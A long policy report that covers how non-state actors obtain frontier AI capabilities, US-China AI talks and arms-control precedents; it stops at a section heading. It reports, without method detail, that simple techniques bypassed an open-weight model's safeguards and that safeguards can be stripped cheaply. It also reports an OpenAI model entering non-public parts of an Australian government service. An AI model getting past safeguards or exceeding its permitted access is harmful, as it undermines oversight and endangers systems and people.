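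## How restricted capabilities reach non-state actors

Identity checks and licences restrict only people who ask a developer for access to its model. A criminal or terrorist group can get similar capabilities by waiting for an open-weight model that does the same things, buying access through someone else's account, using a model trained on a restricted model's answers, stealing the weights, or getting help from a government.

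### Open-weight models that catch up

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 3 December 2026) gives the latest measurement of the gap between open-weight and closed models. It uses an index that puts models from different years on a common scale, and matches each open-weight model to the first publicly available closed model that had reached its score. The best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

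The lag depends partly on the measurement date. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the gap has grown by a day every day since. Raschka also compared only public models, so developers may have reached these scores earlier in private.

Other estimates are a little longer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the average lag in 2026 at four months, compared with three in its October 2025 estimate. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks models can complete. Open-weight models are following the frontier, but these figures don't show them steadily catching up.

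Cyber ability matters more to criminals than general ability. In October, the best open-weight model for cyber work was GLM-5.3 from Z.ai. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that it scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. That was roughly April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and withheld it from the public.

KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), a German account, explains that Z.ai presented the model on 14 August but held back the weights because the model had become better at finding software flaws than planned and Z.ai wanted to strengthen its protections first. Z.ai published the weights two weeks later, less than five months after the Mythos announcement. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 slightly outscored Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding flaws but scored below both at exploiting them.

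Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's extra protections between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, according to *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026). The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor with an interest in this comparison. CAISI's assessment that month also rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far.

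Running the model takes at least 217 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary laptop can handle, but a criminal group could rent the hardware. The developer can prevent this by keeping the weights private, and its government can order it to do so, but neither works once the weights are released.

### What attackers are using

On 22 September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing patches at record rates without a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (NCSC, 2026, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*; Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

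The attackers used software that security professionals had designed for authorised break-in tests. When AI agents operate it, the software searches more thoroughly than a person, learns from failures immediately and costs little to run. The NCSC attributed the low cost largely to the spread of these tools "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Customers' programs connect to a hosted model through an API, so the resellers were selling access to models that developers still controlled.

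The agency found nothing new in the weaknesses that attackers exploited, and standard security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. Attacks using AI have so far mostly harmed organisations that neglected basic security. The tools are also noisy and therefore easy to detect, though future versions may be quieter.

One of the tools, Artex, was reportedly used in an October attack on the European Commission. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-backed groups use it. In South Korea, attackers breached several of the largest banks and other financial institutions within days of each other in late September and early October. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) cites public reports that the attackers used a Chinese open-source testing tool running on a DeepSeek model.

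The British rise began within weeks of GLM-5.3's release, but that doesn't prove the model caused it, since the attack tools were spreading at the same time. Almost all the evidence is about computer crime, and none of these cases is known to involve a terrorist group or a biological weapon.

### Resold and fraudulent accounts

Resellers let buyers use a strong closed model without passing the developer's checks. The NCSC named resellers alongside open models, so resold access is probably common, but there is no good public count.

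Attackers can do serious damage with a hosted model even with its safeguards in place. In 2025 a Chinese state-backed group used Claude to carry out 80–90% of the work in each of its operations, according to ISACA, an association of IT auditors. People stepped in at only four to six decision points per intrusion. A capable criminal gang without state backing might manage something similar.

Developers can shut off an account, unlike a downloaded model, so a criminal who depends on resold access may lose it at any time. Developers are therefore in the best position to stop resale, with help from cloud companies that sell their models and police who can pursue the resellers. Identity checks help only if the developer also monitors how approved customers use their access.

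### Distillation

A criminal group is unlikely to distil a frontier model itself, because training a strong model on another model's answers takes a lot of computing power and skill. But a rival developer can do it and then publish the weights. Distillation helps criminals mainly by making open-weight models more capable, or available sooner, than they would otherwise have been.

The House Committee on Homeland Security and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on Chinese models on 20 November. In it, their Republican chairmen cite federal investigations that found major Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. They conclude that much of China's apparent progress depends on this practice. It may well be widespread, but how much it contributes to the quality of Chinese models is much harder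 to judge, because the same companies also do a lot of their own research.

American developers can reduce distillation by detecting the accounts involved, as Anthropic tries to do with its classifiers. They would reduce it further if they shared what they found, since a company banned by one developer can move to another. The chairmen recommend sharing more information and penalising illicit collection. Chinese developers could stop distilling, and Beijing could make them, but neither has an obvious reason to while distillation helps them catch up.

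### Theft of weights

No theft of a frontier model's weights in 2025 or 2026 is publicly known. This is only mildly reassuring, because a thief would want to keep a theft secret and the victim might too. The best-known leak happened in 2023, when someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA online about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers.

A thief who published stolen weights would in effect turn a closed model into an open-weight one. Foreign intelligence services are the most likely thieves, since they have the hackers to steal a large model and the hardware to run it.

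The developer has to close this route, helped by its government's warnings about spies and hackers. Complaints about security at OpenAI suggest that even a leading company may have needed better protections, although OpenAI says it doesn't keep model weights in the code repository that worried its staff.

### Help from a state

A government could give a criminal or terrorist group a powerful model, or let its own hackers work with such a group. No case of a government handing over a frontier model is publicly known. The FBI's warning about Artex shows that criminals and state-backed groups use some of the same tools, but they could have obtained them independently.

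Help from a state would matter to a non-state group because a model doesn't supply everything an attacker needs. In a forecast to 2027, NCSC analysts expected only highly capable states to get the full benefit of AI in advanced cyber operations. They thought most other groups would adapt commercial and open-source models. A state could supply the missing expertise and protect the group from arrest.

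The evidence of indirect help is much stronger. The House chairmen describe Chinese developers sustaining heavy losses with the help of state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing power. These developers publish models that anyone can download, including criminals whom Beijing would want to prosecute. China could change that policy itself, but other governments could only try to persuade or pressure it to do so.

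### Which route to close first

The following numbers are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose that a criminal group wants a particular restricted capability. Within a year, it has a 0.05 chance of getting it through theft, 0.30 through resold access and 0.90 through an equivalent open-weight model. If the three routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is one minus the chance that all of them fail:

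P = 1 − ∏(1 − p)

| Change | Calculation | P |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 − (0.95 × 0.70 × 0.10) | 0.93 |
| Halve the chances of theft and resold access | 1 − (0.975 × 0.85 × 0.10) | 0.92 |
| Halve the chance of an equivalent open-weight model | 1 − (0.95 × 0.70 × 0.55) | 0.63 |

Halving the probability of two of the three routes hardly changes the result, because the group can still use the third. On these numbers, one agreement that delayed open-weight releases beyond the year would achieve more than a large increase in security at American laboratories. But those who would fund that security may not be able to secure the agreement. American officials can help protect American weights but have little influence over when Moonshot or Z.ai publishes a model.

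The routes also aren't really independent. A stolen model may end up online, and distillation through fraudulent accounts improves open-weight models, so stopping those accounts could slow the open-weight route too. The formula also treats all access as equally dangerous, although an open-weight model remains permanently available to any criminal who can run it, while a reseller's customer might have a filtered model for a week.

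The yearly figure also omits the benefit of delay, because it counts access in January the same as access in December. Suppose instead that an equivalent open-weight model is certain to arrive after four months, and that the risks of theft and resold access are spread evenly over the year. The group would have about a 13% chance of getting the capability through theft or resold access in those four months. Halving the yearly risks would cut that to about 6%. Defenders would then be more likely to have the full four months to find and repair flaws, even though the group would get the capability by the end of the year either way.

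Defenders have to use that time well. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, studied the interval between when a security fix for the Firefox browser is published and when users receive it. For six Firefox releases, GLM-5.3 turned fixes from that interval into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. A head start is therefore much more useful to a software maker that can deliver fixes as soon as it publishes them. A few months may help less against biological weapons, because new vaccines and better disease monitoring usually take longer than a software patch.

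### Chinese models in American companies

The House chairmen worried about dependence on Chinese open-weight models as well as crime. They found that American start-ups and large companies were adopting the models because they were cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the leading American systems. Their examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, where an assistant handles about 80,000 guest and host interactions a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer. Airbnb says its AI work runs overwhelmingly on American models (Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*), but one part of the business could still use Qwen heavily.

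The chairmen compare this with equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which small American telephone companies bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove such equipment. A model could be harder to remove because companies adapt it, rename it and build it into other products.

Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports 12 recommendations, which include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, listing the models used in each product, and building an American open-weight alternative. These measures could reduce dependence on Chinese suppliers, but they would do very little about criminal use, because criminals in other countries could still download GLM-5.3.

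### Whether to restrict open weights

The security argument for restricting access to powerful models is that publishing one can't be undone. The House committee estimates that stripping a published model's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing power, so a developer's tests and filters may protect the public only until someone spends that much. In an essay in Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, Kyle Chan warns of "safety arbitrage", in which malicious users look for the least restrictive system in either the United States or China, which could let one permissive developer undo much of other developers' safety work.

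But defenders can download the same models. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help people secure their systems. A hospital that runs its own copy also can't lose access overnight because of a foreign government's order, as users of Fable 5 did in June. Better basic security would have prevented nearly all the attacks the NCSC saw, whichever model the attackers used.

Mozilla's case for open-weight models rests mainly on competition. On one index, the best open-weight model in September scored three points below the best closed model and cost 60% as much. Without open-weight models, customers would depend on a few companies that set prices and decide who gets access. Mozilla has campaigned for open technology for decades, and Anthropic earns its money from closed models, so neither is neutral. But the price difference is real, and it helps explain why American companies chose Chinese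 models despite the political risk.

Open weights are also useful for research. Anyone can test an open-weight model without asking its developer, whereas Britain's AI Security Institute depends on companies for early access to closed models. A Swiss public consortium also published its model's training data and code. But Mozilla found that none of 16 notable open releases included the full description of its data that the formal definition of open-source AI requires. Outsiders can study what those models do more easily than how their developers made them.

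China has industrial reasons to keep its models open. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) describes a cycle in which low prices and open weights attract users, whose adaptations make the models more useful and attract more users. By March, developers had made more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models. Researchers at a Chinese state academy described the strategy as cheap exports combined with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". Beijing has nonetheless reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. Restricting access would hurt foreign companies that depend on them, but it would also do more to keep the next GLM model from criminals abroad than any US government order could.

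American pressure might make China less likely to restrict open models. MacCarthy and Schonander think China would take a request to do so as an attempt to hold back its industry, and note that the United States doesn't restrict its own. In the Brookings collection, Qi Haotian, a member of the Chinese delegation to an unofficial dialogue with American experts, opposes broad limits on the spread of AI because they could widen the gap with poorer countries. He favours measures aimed at specific dangerous uses.

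Washington debated a ban on open-weight models over the summer and decided against it, according to Mozilla. Congress has since advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026).

A general ban on open-weight models would be hard to justify on this evidence. An American ban would not affect the Chinese models that criminals already use, and it would take cheap tools from many people who do no harm. The case is stronger for delaying the few models with unusually strong cyber or biological abilities until outside testers have examined them and software makers have had time to prepare. Z.ai's two-week pause shows that an open-weight developer can wait when a model turns out stronger than expected, though two weeks was too short to produce safeguards that held. American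 officials have no regular process for asking American open-weight developers to wait, because the August framework reportedly excludes open-weight models.

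## What the United States and China have agreed so far

Keeping powerful open-weight models from criminals would require China's help. The United States and China have discussed AI since 2024. By early December 2026, each had published a promise to hold a dialogue and open a channel for reporting incidents. Neither country promised in its text to keep models from non-state actors, the aim American officials had announced in May.

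| Meeting | What officials said | What the governments published | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Both sides called the talks constructive | Separate summaries, no joint statement | A promised second round that never met |
| Lima, November 2024 | The leaders affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons | A sentence in the official account of the meeting | No known joint measures |
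| Beijing, May 2026 | Bessent promised a protocol on non-state actors | China confirmed a dialogue; the White House published nothing on it at the time | A first session four months later |
| New York and Washington, September 2026 | Bessent proposed a system for reporting incidents | Matching statements on a dialogue and an incident channel | One session on AI, held within trade talks |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Bessent described an understanding on military AI | No known text | No known separate session of the dialogue |

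### Geneva and Lima, 2024

In November 2023 the two governments recognised a need for formal talks on AI, and their delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the results as modest.

Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led the American team. China's foreign ministry sent officials from its department for North America and Oceania, supported by officials from the science, planning, internet and industry agencies. MacCarthy and Schonander write that the mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese political officials let the talks drift into politics and trade. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* is more critical of the American side, and attributes the channel's later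 collapse to its being staffed by generalists whose institutions had neither technical capacity nor authority over frontier models. Both accounts could be right, since a delegation can include people who understand AI but not the agency that tests it.

The Americans also complained about the misuse of AI, "including by China", and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

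The governments later agreed to arrange a second round (Geopolitechs, *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*), but it never took place. In September 2026, Xiao still described the Geneva meeting as the last official dialogue on AI and found the gap of more than two years remarkable (*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026).

In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. This was the first time the two countries' leaders had jointly taken a position on what AI must not decide. In mid-2026, Asia Society still considered it their only concrete understanding on AI. The statement concerned the two governments' own weapons, so it did not affect who could access commercial models.

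### The protocol promised in May 2026

In a CNBC interview recorded during Trump's visit to Beijing, Bessent said on 14 May 2026 that "we're going to set up a protocol" on best practices "to make sure non-state actors don't get ahold of these models". Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that officials had been worried that criminals or terrorists might use Mythos to disrupt markets and the financial system.

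Five days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun confirmed less, saying that Trump and Xi had held constructive discussions and agreed to launch a dialogue between their governments. Geopolitechs reports nothing from him about a protocol, best practices or non-state actors.

A protocol would presumably set out what each side has to do, whereas a dialogue only obliges them to talk. Trump's own comments were closer to the Chinese version. He told Fox News that the leaders had discussed guardrails but that it was "a little hard" to adopt them while the two countries were competing.

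No text of a signed pact is publicly known, although some outlets reported one. Bessent had used the future tense, and the White House had not formally announced even the dialogue when Guo confirmed it. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the leaders discussed the idea in May but did not formalise it.

Expectations for the first session were low. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, thought the two sides might agree on basic terms, such as the definition of a frontier model (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*). On 4 September, Chen (2026) reported in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* that Bessent would lead the American side, but a Treasury spokesperson told Chen that no meeting was planned.

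### The September texts

Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who handles China's trade negotiations, in New York on 20 September. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the two countries now had a dialogue on AI and that the United States had proposed a way for each to notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. China's commerce ministry confirmed on 24 September that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI as part of the eighth round of their trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). The round also covered tariffs and new trade and investment councils, and it is not publicly known how much of it concerned AI.

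Trump and Xi met at the White House that day. Before the meeting, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", claimed that China agreed, and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Justice Department. In *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, Roytburg (2026) contrasts this with Xi's remark a few hours later that AI should always stay under human control. Trump's Treasury secretary had already privately proposed a new mechanism to the Chinese.

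The White House published the results on 25 September in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's State Council issued its version the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages of both, which are almost identical. Under both, the two countries will "exchange views on risks and benefits" and set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

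The two governments' accounts differ in small but revealing ways. The White House said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026" and the State Council said "in November 2026", so an October meeting would have satisfied only the American text. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the White House named the forum the Super Intelligence Dialogue and announced that the leaders had agreed to use that term. The State Council continued to call it the AI Dialogue. If the two governments could not agree on a name for the subject, they will probably find it much harder to agree on which models count as dangerous.

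Neither passage mentions non-state actors, the protocol, testing before release or limits on access. The closest statement on the Chinese side was Xi's suggestion to Trump that the two countries "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI". Such misuse could include terrorism, but Xi made the remark in conversation and did not tie it to any action.

The governments also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). If an AI system disrupted a military network, either arrangement might apply, and it is unclear which officials would handle communications.

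### What the incident channel is for

The channel is meant to stop one country from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. An incident of this kind already crossed a border in June 2026, when an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed records about individuals.

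Suppose the service had belonged to China's government instead. Chinese investigators would have seen an intrusion from an American company that works closely with the NSA, and some would have suspected espionage. A quick message from Washington could have explained what had happened and told them where to look for damage. But the message would have depended on several steps:

- OpenAI would have had to notice the intrusion and tell the US government, which Executive Order 14409 does not oblige it to do.
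- An American official would have had to decide that the incident was serious enough to report. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public definition of a reportable incident.
- That official would have had to know whom to contact. Neither government has named the people who will staff the channel.
- The Chinese recipient would have had to believe the message and know what to do next. Public statements do not cover what should follow an alert.

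In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche compares the channel with Cold War crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow. He warns that without a shared understanding of how to respond, a government could still treat a technical failure as an attack.

Bessent has also described the threshold for notification in different ways. In September he spoke of incidents that could threaten national security, and in November of serious incidents involving a country's models. The published texts refer only to "incidents". He promised swift notification but did not specify a number of hours. Domestic rules would not ensure speed either, because a developer could meet California's usual 15-day deadline and still leave the US government with nothing to report to China for two weeks.

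It is also unclear whether the channel covers criminals. If a gang used GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, to attack a bank in Ohio, Z.ai couldn't see who was running the downloaded copy, and Chinese officials might know nothing about the attack. It would be useful for Washington to call Beijing for help finding the attackers or understanding the model, but Bessent described a government reporting trouble with its own models.

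China and the United States have a poor record with direct lines. American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade by mistake. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that named contacts, emergency procedures and a way of classifying incidents would help, and that rivals could set these up before they trusted each other. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, thought the mechanism would be easy to set up but doubted that the governments would use it well. He also pointed out that it left out the companies, which would usually be first to know about an incident.

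There are no publicly known reports that the channel is operating. Seven weeks after the September summit, Bessent still described it as something the two governments had agreed to establish.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations, a New York non-profit, that he expected the two sides to use their next exchange to compare best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary had listed neither topic. Testing practices are at least related to the May protocol, since a government has to recognise a dangerous model before it can restrict access to it. But *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the talks would involve no commitment to slow AI development.

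Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the annual summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but neither government is known to have published any. At the summit, Trump spoke against global rules for AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

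Bessent announced the most specific result the next day, again on CNBC. He said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He counted this among the trip's main achievements.

Bessent described the agreement both as covering "any military decisions" made by AI and, much more narrowly, as a rule that "no major military operation" should begin without a human. A drone that chose its own targets after a general had ordered the operation would violate the first version but comply with the second.

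The Shenzhen understanding covers much more than the Lima statement, which concerned only nuclear weapons, but the evidence for it is weaker. That evidence is Bessent's account, and no Chinese confirmation or written text is publicly known. More than a week later, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

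By 17 November, the day before the Shenzhen summit opened, the governments had announced no date for the November session of the dialogue. By early December no separate session, agenda or result was publicly known. Officials may have met without announcing it, or the governments may count the leaders' conversation as the session, since Bessent had said beforehand that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. In that second case, the specialists who would have to compare testing methods have probably not yet done so.

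### Expertise and authority

Mistrust is one reason progress has been slow. Another, Asia Society argues, is that in both countries the people who know how to test frontier models are not the ones with the power to act on the results. Its analysis predates the September agreement, but most of the arrangements it describes are still in place.

| Role | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the AI talks | Treasury, under Bessent | He Lifeng, through the trade consultations |
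| Testing frontier models | CAISI; the NSA for cyber abilities; the Energy Department for nuclear risks | State-backed institutes such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory |
| Clearing models for public use | No agency, though Commerce can restrict foreign access | The Cyberspace Administration of China, which registers generative AI services |
| Industrial planning and chips | Commerce, through export controls | The National Development and Reform Commission and the industry ministry |
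| Speaking on global AI rules | State Department and the White House | Foreign ministry |

American expertise is spread across agencies. CAISI has tested more frontier models than any other civilian body, but it can't block a release. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency has assessed Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024. Trump listens to Bessent, who has the authority to negotiate but only a small staff to coordinate these agencies.

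Sending CAISI to meet Chinese experts would be awkward because it assesses Chinese models for the US government, so they might see its staff as adversaries gathering information. Asia Society adds that American officials, including CAISI's, have so far not engaged seriously with China's AI safety researchers, even at international meetings that both attended.

The nearest Chinese equivalent, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of institutes and does no testing itself, though several of its members do. One of them, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on an American trade blacklist, which would complicate any exchange with it. The Cyberspace Administration requires developers to register generative AI services and submit security assessments, a power no American agency has. But it focuses mainly on online information and data, and no Chinese body combines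 authority over releases with expertise in frontier risks. The foreign ministry can speak for China abroad but can't give orders to the planning commission, the security services or the army.

Between 2024 and 2026, the talks moved from diplomats to economic officials. This gives them more political weight than the Geneva meeting had, because Bessent and He meet regularly and report to leaders who care about trade. It also means that AI safety is discussed alongside tariffs and chips. MacCarthy and Schonander had advised keeping those subjects apart, so that neither government would withhold a safety measure to try to win a trade concession.

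Even an exchange between the right experts could be hindered by disagreement over access to models. Chinese researchers argue that they can't judge a model's safety without examining it, and American officials tend to hear this as a request for sensitive technology. Officials in Washington regard the testing agreements between American developers and the US government as a safety measure, but the agreements strengthen Beijing's belief that those companies are becoming part of the American security state.

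### Reasons for talking, and complaints

Both governments give shared danger as a reason to talk, but each also has other reasons. Bessent said in May that there would be no discussions if China were ahead. He wanted to put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into the arrangements and then "roll those out to the world", Lawder reported. By November he was stressing the need to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems.

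Chinese officials present the dialogue as part of a stable relationship with Washington. According to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026), Guo said in September that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, but he welcomed talks with the Americans. Foreign Minister Wang Yi went further in October, calling for the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026)). Trump has rejected global rules, so the dialogue suits Beijing's relations with Washington better than it suits Beijing's wider plans.

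The main American complaint is that Chinese firms are copying American models. On 8 September, less than two weeks before Bessent met He, three US agencies including the NSA formally accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models. The six firms included DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. China called the accusation "groundless". Officials often describe distillation as theft, but the agencies are not known to have accused anyone of taking model weights.

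Washington also complains about cyberattacks. Before the September summit, it planned to raise AI-directed attacks with Xi, according to The Next Web's *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports*. In November Bessent said attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models, and concluded that the best defence was for American laboratories to keep their lead. That is a strange answer to the problem he had raised in May, because a criminal with a downloaded Chinese model is no less dangerous when an American company has a better one, unless defenders can get the better model and use it in time.

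China's oldest complaint is about American export controls on chips. It objected to them at Geneva, and Xi made loosening them one of his main requests in September. By the time of the Beijing summit in May, the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200, its second most powerful chip. BigGo Finance reported that the United States tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips just before the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent confirmed afterwards that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence, and said Chinese companies had ordered few of them because they were trying to develop their own.

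Beijing also objects to being left out. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, a reporter asked the foreign ministry about an AI supply chain agreement that the United States had signed with nine countries. *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (曾, 2026) reports that spokesperson Mao Ning criticised "closed and exclusive" circles in AI. China has its own grouping, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which it launched in July with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy.

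These complaints affect whether the two countries could ever restrict access to models together. In ABC News's *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said that both want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a means of competing, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult. MacCarthy and Schonander expect Chinese officials to see a request to hold back weights as an attempt to slow their companies down, and the chip controls and Bessent's open wish to stay ahead make that reaction more likely.

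## Arms-control precedents and how far they apply

The United States and the Soviet Union mistrusted each other at least as much as Washington and Beijing do now, but they still made agreements about dangerous technology. Some kept weapons from other countries and from terrorists. Others were meant to stop an accident between the two sides' forces from starting a war. The two governments also made promises that neither could check, with mixed results.

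### Keeping weapons from third parties

In May 2026, Bessent wanted to keep powerful models from non-state actors. Governments have made arrangements with a similar aim for nuclear material, missiles and other weapons since the 1960s.

| Arrangement | Parties | Main duty | Checks | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970 | 191 states, counting North Korea | Five nuclear powers must not pass on weapons; all other members must not acquire them | Inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Nine states have nuclear weapons; President Kennedy had feared 15 to 25 by the 1970s |
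| Nuclear Suppliers Group, formed in 1975 | 48 governments, including the US, Russia and China | License listed nuclear exports and attach conditions to them | None, though members tell each other about sales they refuse | Made open purchases much harder; members exempted India from a key rule in 2008 |
| Missile Technology Control Regime, 1987 | 35 governments, including Russia but not China | Normally refuse to export missiles that can carry 500 kg for 300 km | None | Helped end Argentina's Condor II missile; North Korea still sold missiles to Iran and Pakistan |
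| UN Security Council Resolution 1540, 2004 | All UN members | Give no support to non-state actors seeking nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and outlaw their efforts | A committee reviews national reports | More than 180 states have reported at least once |
| Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism, 2006 | 90 states, led by the US and Russia | Eight voluntary principles | None | Nearly 80 joint activities by 2016; no official meetings since 2022 |

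Only the Non-Proliferation Treaty has inspectors. Much of their work is bookkeeping with nuclear material. They calculate how much is missing from a plant as follows:

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg. It should then have 110 kg. If inspectors find 104 kg, 6 kg are unaccounted for. Some of that may be measurement error, but the IAEA treats 8 kg as roughly enough for one bomb, so the plant would have to explain the gap.

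This method can't protect model weights. A thief who copies them leaves the original behind, so inspectors checking the developer's inventory would find nothing missing. Inspectors could count the chips that models run on, but they couldn't determine from that count how many copies of a model exist.

Inspections also failed in Iraq, which ran a secret nuclear weapons programme until the 1991 Gulf War while IAEA inspectors checked only the material it had declared. The IAEA later asked states to give inspectors wider access, and many agreed. An AI inspector who saw only the models a developer chose to submit could likewise miss the ones it withheld.

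Countries agreed to forgo nuclear weapons partly because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty preserved their right to peaceful nuclear technology and committed the nuclear powers to negotiate about disarmament. China would probably want a similar bargain on AI. Qi Haotian objects that broad limits could leave poorer countries further behind, which is close to the complaint that the treaty's promise of peaceful technology was meant to answer.

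In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Seven supplier countries, including both superpowers, responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group. When one member refuses a sale, it informs the others, and they are not supposed to make the same sale without consulting it first. AI developers have no equivalent rule, so a customer Anthropic turns down can apply to OpenAI or download GLM-5.3.

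AI suppliers are few enough for such a rule to be possible. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds*, an essay on US-Chinese cooperation, counts about two dozen frontier laboratories in the two countries and warns that time to coordinate them is running out. But a nuclear supplier decides on one customer at a time, whereas a company that publishes its model weights supplies everyone at once, so a group of AI suppliers would have to agree on what to publish as well as whom to serve.

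The Missile Technology Control Regime is a political understanding, so a member that breaks it does not violate a treaty. Its threshold, a payload of 500 kg and a range of 300 km, has lasted since 1987 and is easy to apply because engineers can calculate both figures for a missile. An AI threshold would need frequent revision and a test that both governments could use, but the official American benchmark for cyber capabilities is classified.

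Resolution 1540 is the only arrangement in the table that is both legally binding and mainly about non-state actors. The Security Council adopted it unanimously in 2004, after investigators exposed a network run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan that had sold nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. A government that gave terrorists an AI model to help them make a biological weapon would arguably already be in breach. The resolution doesn't cover cyberattacks, which were the main worry about Mythos. A new resolution could bind every UN member without each having to ratify a treaty, but the United States, China or Russia could veto it.

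### Two rivals against nuclear terrorism

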